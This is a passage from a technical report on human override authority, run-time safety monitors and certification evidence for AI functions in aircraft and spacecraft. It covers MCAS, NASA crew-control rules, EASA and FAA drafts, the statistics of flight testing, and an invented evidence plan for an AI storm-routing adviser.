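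The calculation depends on the protection having correct data. If the angle-of-attack reading is false, a hard limit may prevent the pilot from making even an ordinary manoeuvre. The FAA's more recent conditions therefore require that protections do not interfere with the manoeuvres a pilot needs in normal and emergency operations.

### What the captain's authority covers

Under US law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule to the extent the emergency demands. ICAO's rules also give the pilot in command final authority. US pilots may depart from a controller's clearance to follow TCAS without first declaring an emergency.

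This authority concerns what other people may order a pilot to do. It doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will carry out every command, since the FAA accepts hard limits. The Lion Air captain had full legal authority over his aircraft, but its manuals omitted the function he was trying to counteract. Legal authority works as a safeguard only if the pilot also knows what the machine is doing, has a control that stops it and has time to use it.

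### Crew control of spacecraft

For spacecraft that carry people, NASA (2023) requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand. The exception is during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, if the structural and heating margins are so tight that the crew could only do what the automatic guidance was already doing.

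Choosing among options that the guidance system offers doesn't count as manual control under this standard. An astronaut who could only approve or refuse an AI's proposed landing sites would therefore not have the control that NASA requires. NASA wants the crew to be able to fly any path the spacecraft is capable of. It considers an independent control system that bypasses the faulty guidance to be the most robust way to provide this.

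Because people make mistakes, the standard requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one accidental action by an operator without a catastrophe, even after a part has failed. If a launch vehicle is about to fail catastrophically, the spacecraft must start the abort automatically, because there is no time to ask for human approval. The crew and the ground can also start an abort, since they may have information that the automatic system lacks.

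NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the Starship lunar lander will meet the manual-control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's Inspector General warned in March that automation could become the only way to land if no solution is found before the critical design review. NASA OIG's later *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as open.

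NASA waived its manual control requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon, but by then the company had years of experience with the cargo version. Starship will have no comparable record before it carries a crew to the Moon. The Inspector General also pointed out that astronauts used manual control on every Apollo landing (ISS Tracker, *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*). Those landings are good evidence that trained crews can land by hand, but weak evidence about modern automation, which has far better sensors and computers. The stronger argument for manual control is that nobody can rule out every fault in complex software, and a crew descending to the Moon has no one nearby to rescue it.

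### The case for an override and the case against

The best argument for an override is that a person may recognise a fault the designers never considered. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the stabiliser and landed safely. Without that switch, they would probably have crashed.

The rescue on that flight depended partly on an extra pilot who was in the cockpit and helped the crew. The next crew didn't get a full account of what had happened. An override is most useful if it is one obvious control that works the same way whatever the fault, since a crew may have to use it before they know what is wrong.

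The best argument against an override is that the pilot may be the reason the protection is acting. The F-16 student who blacked out in 2016 could not have used one. A disoriented pilot is more dangerous, because he or she may wrongly feel that the jet is level and fight the recovery that is saving it. The Tupolev's pilots were awake, trained and discussing the problem, and they still chose to follow the wrong instruction.

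An invented example shows when an override helps. Suppose a protective system intervenes 1,000 times. If its sensors agree, 10 of the interventions are wrong, and if they disagree, 300 are. Pilots with plenty of time stop 80% of the wrong interventions and 1% of the right ones. With only a few seconds, they stop 20% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The table shows the number of wrong interventions that continue plus the number of right ones that the pilots stop.

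| | No override | Override with plenty of time | Override with a few seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree | 10 | 12 | 58 |
| Sensors disagree | 300 | 67 | 275 |

The override makes the harm almost six times worse when the data are good and time is short, because correct interventions are so common that even a 5% pilot error rate does more harm than catching the faults prevents. It prevents more than three-quarters of the harm when the data are bad and pilots have plenty of time. The example treats all mistakes as equally serious. The case for an override is weaker if stopping a correct pull-up is usually fatal and a needless pull-up is usually harmless.

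### Letting authority depend on time and data

These results suggest that authority should vary with the situation, and to some extent it already does. NASA lets the automated system act first when a launch is failing and lets the crew take over in most other phases. Airbus airliners drop some of their protections if too many sensors fail or disagree, which gives pilots more freedom when the computers have less reliable data.

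Handing control to people when sensors fail can also be dangerous. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic, leaving both the crew and the computers with unreliable data. The autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped their protection against stalling. The surprised crew pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

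A system whose authority depends on data quality also needs a reliable way to measure that quality. Hitomi's software treated its correct star tracker as faulty. The unit on Qantas 72 sent false data without marking them as invalid, and the original MCAS used only one sensor, so it had no second reading to compare. If a system uses the same data to act and to check whether those data are reliable, one error can make both fail, which is called a common-cause failure. The check has to use an independent measurement, such as the power from a satellite's solar panels.

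Continuous shifts of authority would also be hard for a crew to follow. Pilots need to know at every moment whether the aircraft will carry out their commands, and other aircraft may depend on this too. TCAS works only if both crews follow the same rule, so neither crew can set its own threshold for trusting it. A few fixed states, which the crew practise in training and the aircraft announces clearly, are more practical than having a computer recalculate every second who is in charge.

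In the worst case, when the data is bad and only seconds remain, the example gives little reason to prefer either the machine or the pilot. It is better to limit the harm a wrong intervention can do. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once, and stays within a limit that lets the pilots counteract it. This works because a 737 MAX can fly without MCAS. A system that pulls a jet out of a dive has to act more forcefully, so it needs better data before it acts.

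If nobody is on board and the radio link is too slow, there may be no person who can take over when the sensors disagree. Authority should not pass to the AI function, which may be using the same bad data. Engineers can instead choose a recovery that depends on as few measurements as possible. For example, a drone in open airspace could climb slowly, and a satellite could turn using only its sun sensor and reaction wheels.

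## What evidence regulators ask for and what tests can prove

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished binding rules specifically for AI in aircraft, so an AI function has to meet the rules for ordinary aircraft systems. Those rules require stronger evidence when a failure could do more harm. For the most dangerous failures, no realistic amount of flight testing would be enough, so developers have to combine several kinds of evidence.

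### Which rules are binding and which are still drafts

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, applies to aircraft makers indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA is turning the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025.

The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, which EASA classes as Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will at first limit how critical an AI function may be, and that the AI will not be allowed to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records.

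The comment period for the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, from June, is non-binding guidance. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning, and AI that reasons from explicit rules. EASA took comments until August 12. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes two ways of overseeing Level 3 systems. In *remote oversight*, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent system replaces that person. Something like an independent constraint layer would then fill a role that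 the AI Act assigns to human oversight, and lawyers may well dispute whether a machine can do so.

Guidance can become binding for a single product through *special conditions*, which authorities write for aircraft with features that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It is a plan and sets no requirements for developers. In it, the FAA favours an incremental approach, treats AI that has finished learning differently from AI that keeps learning in service, and leaves responsibility with people. In July 2026, Military Aerospace reported that the FAA was still developing its guidance.

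Both agencies are helping to develop an industry standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, but it is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. As of late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31.

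The draft covers only models that developers train offline on labelled examples, and only up to assurance level C. Engineers must first assess the hazards, and they can't use the standard if the assessment calls for a higher level. The draft also doesn't cover networks trained by reinforcement learning, like the one that pointed the CubeSat away from the Sun. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of that gap in June 2027.

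According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the draft standard sets out two cycles of design and checking for developers, one for the model and one for the version that runs on the aircraft's own hardware. The paper predicts that regulators will accept the standard as a way to comply with the coming European rules.

No regulator certifies satellite software the way aviation regulators certify airliner software. A customer makes the ECSS standards binding by writing them into a mission's contract, and NASA requires the spacecraft that carry its crews to meet its own rules.

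The table compares the role these documents give people and how they treat a monitor. It also includes the run-time assurance standard F3269-21 and NASA recommendations from *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023).

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Role of people | Does a monitor reduce the assurance the AI function needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Must be able to oversee the AI and intervene | Possibly, if it lowers the safety impact of a failure |
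| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance | May be remote or absent at Level 3 | A machine may take over oversight, but this is not a stated discount |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Keep responsibility | Sets no rule |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft standard | Outside its scope | Cannot raise the level C ceiling |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published voluntary standard | May replace the AI function or the backup | Yes, the AI function needs no assurance of its own |
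| NASA's run-time assurance recommendations | Preliminary advice | Not specified | No |
| ECSS standards | Binding by contract | Must be able to switch each autonomous function off | Yes, by one step |
| NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft | Binding on NASA's missions unless waived | Crew must be able to override and steer | A monitor does not replace crew control |

The machine-learning standard covers human factors less than it should, leaving them to a separate report that is also a draft. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) offers a method for analysing how a pilot and an aircraft divide the work. It helps engineers check whether each has enough authority for its assigned tasks, for example whether a pilot who must prevent a bad turn can stop one. But the guide does not recommend which tasks to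 automate, assumes one pilot per aircraft, and is not a way of complying with any regulation.

### How much credit a monitor earns

ASTM and NASA disagree about whether a developer may fly an unassured neural network if a good monitor watches it. ASTM's standard allows this. Brat and Pai recommend against it. They want the monitor to be at least as well assured as the function it watches, and they want the AI function to meet its own obligations as if there were no monitor.

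Their reason is that engineers have to show that the whole system is safe, and the AI function and the monitor may affect each other in unexpected ways. If they do, a well-assured AI function provides a second safeguard. Brat and Pai also point out that, under the ASTM standard, designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for poor design. They argue that nobody can tell whether the AI function's design is poor without applying assurance objectives to it.

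This is a good argument for some assurance of the AI function, because a worse function gives the monitor more chances to fail. Taken literally, though, it would defeat much of the purpose of a monitor, which is to allow functions that developers can't assure to the highest levels.

One compromise comes from conventional avionics, where a level A monitor watches a level C function. If the machine-learning standard is published as drafted, developers would have a recognised way to bring a network up to level C, and could then use it with a level A monitor in a more critical system. The draft does not change existing system-level standards, so they appear to allow this approach. Regulators would still have to accept that the monitor detects every relevant failure, which Fenn and colleagues doubted.

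ECSS applies a similar compromise to spacecraft. Its standard for software product assurance lets engineers place the software in a critical function one category lower if there is a separate safeguard, which can be hardware, other software or an operating procedure. Software that guards against the most severe failures has to meet the top category itself.

Brat and Pai also recommend conditions for giving a monitor any credit. Engineers should verify that the recovery function works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. The conditions that make the AI function fail must not also disable the monitor or the recovery function. The aircraft's safety analysis should include ways the monitor itself could cause harm, and the system should record data for investigators.

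Brat and Pai also suggest that a higher rate of false warnings may be tolerable when the stakes are higher. The designers of automatic ground collision avoidance instead ranked avoiding needless pull-ups above preventing crashes, partly because pilots could switch the system off. If an AI function can't switch off its monitor, the developer has more room to accept false warnings, but the operator can still lose patience with the monitor.

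*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. The paper presents a design in which the monitor and the machine-learning components use each other's results, and reports that this design keeps its formal safety guarantees. A developer who adopts this approach has more to prove, because an error could spread through each new connection. The developer would need evidence that the monitor stays safe whatever the AI function sends it.

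EASA gives more credit to independent checking when the AI is a tool, which in aviation means software that an organisation uses in its work, such as a program that drafts test cases for engineers. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

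This position doesn't exempt an AI function on an aircraft just because a monitor checks it. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows AI tools as separate work from the rulemaking, in a phase that runs to 2027. Even for a tool, "fully" is a demanding condition. For example, a monitor that checks a route's fuel and terrain clearance hasn't verified the weather forecast used to plan the route, and a reviewer who misses 30% of unsafe proposals hasn't fully verified the proposals.

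Full verification is realistic when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. The safety nets for collision avoidance nearly meet this condition, because the software can compare the network's advice with the correct advice for every encounter in the table. Few route decisions have a similar set of correct answers to check against.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its mistakes. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. That would rule out much of what Levels 2 and 3 describe, and it would be hard to apply where waiting for a person is more dangerous than letting the AI act,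 as with an unconscious pilot.

### Why flight hours cannot prove a one-in-a-billion rate

Suppose a system fails at a rate of p per flight hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it flies n hours without a failure is:

chance of no failures = e^(−p × n).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a team needs enough hours that a system with that rate would get through them only 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the team needs:

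n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, that comes to about three billion hours without a failure. The table gives the result for three of the severity classes and for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
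| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion. Retraining the AI function could also disqualify some of the earlier hours.

The draft machine-learning standard stops at level C, the level for major failures. That is about the strictest level at which a large operator could check failure rates by counting flight hours. With this limit, a few years of service can show whether the first learned systems fail more often than their assurance suggested.

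DO-178, aviation's software standard, gives software an assurance level instead of a measured failure rate. Nobody flew an airliner's flight-control code for three billion hours to establish that it meets its target. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore overstates how much the standard measures when it cites DO-178 as proof that highly complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds.

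The same calculation applies to small numbers of trials. If a system fails 19% of the time, the chance that it passes 14 independent trials in a row is:

0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05.

Fourteen successes in fourteen trials therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The 14 test points that Guardrails completed on the X-62A differed from one another and were not independent, so 19% is not an estimate of its failure rate, but it does show that the count alone is weak evidence of reliability. The proof, the simulations and the data recorded during each manoeuvre are much better reasons to trust the filter.

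| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate they still allow, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A simulator can produce thousands of trials overnight, but they are useful for this calculation only if they resemble real operation and differ from each other in ways that could affect the result. A thousand simulated landings with the same fog model test the AI function only in fog as that model represents it.

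According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA asks developers to show that there are no safety gaps in the conditions for which they designed an AI function. Its guidance suggests dividing those conditions into small boxes and examining the data and the model's stability in each. Six conditions, such as wind, visibility and the angle of the Sun, with ten bands each, produce a million boxes, and ten conditions produce ten billion. Testing each of the ten billion boxes once would take almost four months at 1,000 simulations a second, and one success doesn't show that the function works everywhere in that box.

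### How a monitor makes the numbers smaller

Splitting the safety claim between an AI function and a monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. To show that uncorrected unsafe commands occur less than once in ten million hours by testing the whole system, a team would need 30 million hours of testing.

The team could instead show that the AI function issues fewer than one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours without an unsafe command. It could then show that the monitor and recovery fail on fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe commands, which takes 30,000 simulated unsafe commands without a failure. If the monitor and recovery fail independently of the AI function, multiplying the two rates gives the target (see the earlier example of a shared sensor).

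Each half has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can be at least 90% confident in the result after months of testing instead of a century of flying.

A shared sensor or unusual weather could still cause both the AI and its monitor to fail, and the team would have to show that this happens less than once in ten million hours. Showing it by counting failures in operation would take the same 30 million hours that splitting the requirement between them was meant to avoid. The team therefore has to design the two to be independent and deliberately search for faults that make both fail.

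### What the other kinds of evidence add

Developers can make up for missing flight hours with evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for rare failures. None of it is enough alone.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of the monitor | The code follows its specification for every input the proof covers | Whether the specification sets the right limits |
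| Fault injection | How the system responds to faults that engineers chose | How often those faults occur, or what other faults would do |
| Failure search in simulation | Conditions that defeat the system | How common those conditions are, or whether others remain |
| Hardware tests | Errors in timing, wiring and connections | Rare events, or effects that the test equipment leaves out |
| Shadow mode | How often the AI's decisions look wrong on live data | Where its decisions would have led, or how people would respond |
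| Staged authority | Performance under the conditions of the current stage | Performance under the next stage's conditions |
| Service monitoring | Unexpected problems and gradual decline | Anything before people depend on the system |

**Formal proof** suits monitors because they are small. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) is about Copilot, a NASA system that turns an engineer's description of a monitor into C code. Each time Copilot generates a monitor, a separate program tries to prove that the code and the description give the same outputs for the same inputs. This can rule out a class of programming errors, but it can't help if the description is wrong. For example, a proof that MCAS followed its design would not have shown that the design was unsafe.

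In **fault injection**, engineers deliberately freeze a sensor, delay a message or cut the power to one computer. They need to vary the timing as well as the type of fault, since the software on Qantas flight 72 failed only when spikes came at one particular interval. They should also inject the same fault into every copy of a component. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear power stations, software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

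In a **failure search**, a program varies the wind, traffic and sensor errors in a simulation and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to an accident. In an hour, it may find a combination that random tests would take years to reach. Because the program deliberately looks for failures, the number it finds doesn't indicate how often they occur in flight. If it finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed them.

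Test results can also improve the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes run-time monitors that account for how close the system is to conditions in which earlier tests found failures. For example, if simulations show that a network misjudges distances in low sunlight, the monitor could require a larger margin at dusk. This is more useful than relying only on the AI function's own confidence, because an independent check matters most when the data differ from the training data, and *GURU* notes that uncertainty estimates become less reliable under those conditions.

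**Hardware tests** catch problems that a model of the system hides, such as the overly frequent commands that processor tests exposed on the CubeSat.

**Shadow mode** then exposes the AI function to real weather, radio traffic and sensor noise at no risk. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed concept paper allows such "shadow operations" as a source of service experience. It also proposes that an AI function with a proven net safety benefit could drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A developer couldn't claim that credit merely for having a monitor, because the credit is for making flying safer overall.

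Under **staged authority**, an operator lets the AI function act in easy conditions first and extends its authority as evidence accumulates. The main danger is that success in easy conditions makes people confident about hard ones, even though a hundred days of operation in calm weather provide very little evidence of how the function will perform in a thunderstorm.

**Service monitoring** continues for as long as the system flies. It is the only evidence that includes all the habits, shortcuts and failures of real operation, but a rare problem may take years to appear.

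### An evidence plan for an AI route adviser

An invented example shows how these methods work together. An airline wants an AI function that proposes routes around storms during cruise. A monitor checks each route before the crew sees it, and the aircraft changes course only if a pilot approves.

The monitor checks that each route stays a set distance from storms, leaves enough fuel, avoids closed airspace and keeps the aircraft within reach of a suitable airport. It uses the aircraft's own weather radar, while the AI function relies mainly on a weather feed from the ground. If a route fails any of these checks, the monitor blocks it, alerts the crew and leaves the aircraft on its present course. That course may lead into a storm, so the alert has to come early enough for the pilots to plan a route themselves.

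Engineers begin by rating the hazards. Suppose they rate flying an unsafe route as a major failure, because the crew would still have radar, fuel gauges and time to correct it. The limit is then one such failure per 100,000 flight hours, and the AI function falls within the scope of the draft machine-learning standard.

The AI function makes one proposal every five flight hours. The team sets out to show that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and that the monitor misses fewer than one unsafe proposal in 100:

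0.2 per hour × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 500,000 hours.

This is five times better than the limit, leaving some margin for shared faults. The calculation includes no safety benefit from the pilots, in keeping with the FAA's view that quantifying crew error isn't feasible. The gate is meant to catch mistakes that the monitor's four limits don't cover, such as a route that conflicts with a controller's instruction.

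The team writes down what it will measure, and what result would count as success, before the tests begin.

| Measure | Target | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught by pilots | More than 70% of the unsafe routes that reach them | 100 crews each see one unsafe route among 50, and at least 80 refuse it |
| Needless refusals | Pilots refuse under 5% of safe routes, and the monitor blocks under 1% | The crews' 4,900 safe routes, and 10,000 safe routes from past flights |
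| Decision time | 95% of decisions within two minutes | Timing in the same simulator sessions, including busy ones |
| Missed breaches | The monitor misses fewer than 1% of unsafe routes for each limit | 300 unsafe routes for each of the four limits, with no misses |
| Recovery success | The crew reaches a safe route after more than 99% of blocks | Each crew handles three blocked routes, with no failures |
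| Shared faults | No single fault produces an unsafe route that the monitor passes | 2,400 runs with injected faults |

Planted errors have to be rare, as explained earlier, so each crew sees only one unsafe route. If 80 of the 100 crews refuse it, the team can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is above 70%. An 80% refusal rate would be poor for a monitor but may be realistic for people.

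Each of the 100 crews handles three blocked routes and may improve with practice, so the 300 results are not fully independent. The team should report each crew's first blocked route separately from the later two.

To support the two-minute target, the software should also make each proposal expire while the crew still has time to do something else. If a storm is ten minutes ahead, a pilot who takes two minutes to respond has eight left. If it is only three minutes ahead, the system should alert the crew immediately instead of asking them to consider a new route.

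To test for shared faults, engineers list every input that could affect both the AI function and the monitor. Testing four kinds of fault in each of 12 inputs on 50 recorded flights takes 2,400 runs. If a wrong fuel reading makes a long detour look safe to both, the team should give the monitor a second estimate, such as the fuel loaded before departure minus the fuel the engines have burned. The team shouldn't argue that such readings are rare, because it has no way to show that.

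### From past flights to passengers

The airline first runs the AI function on recordings of past flights. By then analysts know where each storm went, so they can judge every proposal with information that neither the AI function nor the monitor had. Without that information, they could not distinguish an unsafe route that the monitor passed from a safe one.

The simulator tests come next, followed by shadow mode on ten aircraft. To show that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the team needs about 3,000 proposals with none unsafe, or 15,000 flight hours. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, that takes six months. If one proposal is unsafe, the team needs about 4,750 in total, which takes nine or ten months. The test period has to include the storm season, because a test without it would be easy to pass and would prove little.

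After that, crews may approve routes only when the storm is at least ten minutes away and the aircraft carries extra fuel. The airline decides in advance what would end this stage. A missed breach would suspend the system until engineers understood what had happened. If engineers retrained the AI function, they would have to test it again on the recorded flights and in shadow mode, but they could keep the evidence for the monitor if it hadn't changed.

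In service, the ten aircraft produce about 6,000 proposals a year. If the share of unsafe proposals doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, their number would rise from six a year to 12, or from about one every two months to one a month. The airline could take most of a year to notice the change. It would notice sooner if it also tracked proposals that come close to a limit, because those are more common.

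Refusals are harder to interpret. If pilots almost never refuse a route, the AI's routes may be excellent or the pilots may have stopped checking them. Service records don't show which, and nobody can plant unsafe routes on a passenger flight to find out. The airline can plant them in the simulator sessions its pilots already attend, and compare the share that pilots catch from year to year.

Suppose the system does well and the airline asks to replace approval with a veto, so that the aircraft turns unless a pilot objects. The monitor's test results would still apply, but the approval gate's results would not, because crews in the simulator had to answer before the aircraft turned. The engineers would also have to reassess the hazard. If they now rated an unsafe route as hazardous, the limit would be one in ten million hours, and the plan's result of one in 500,000 hours would be 20 times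 too high.
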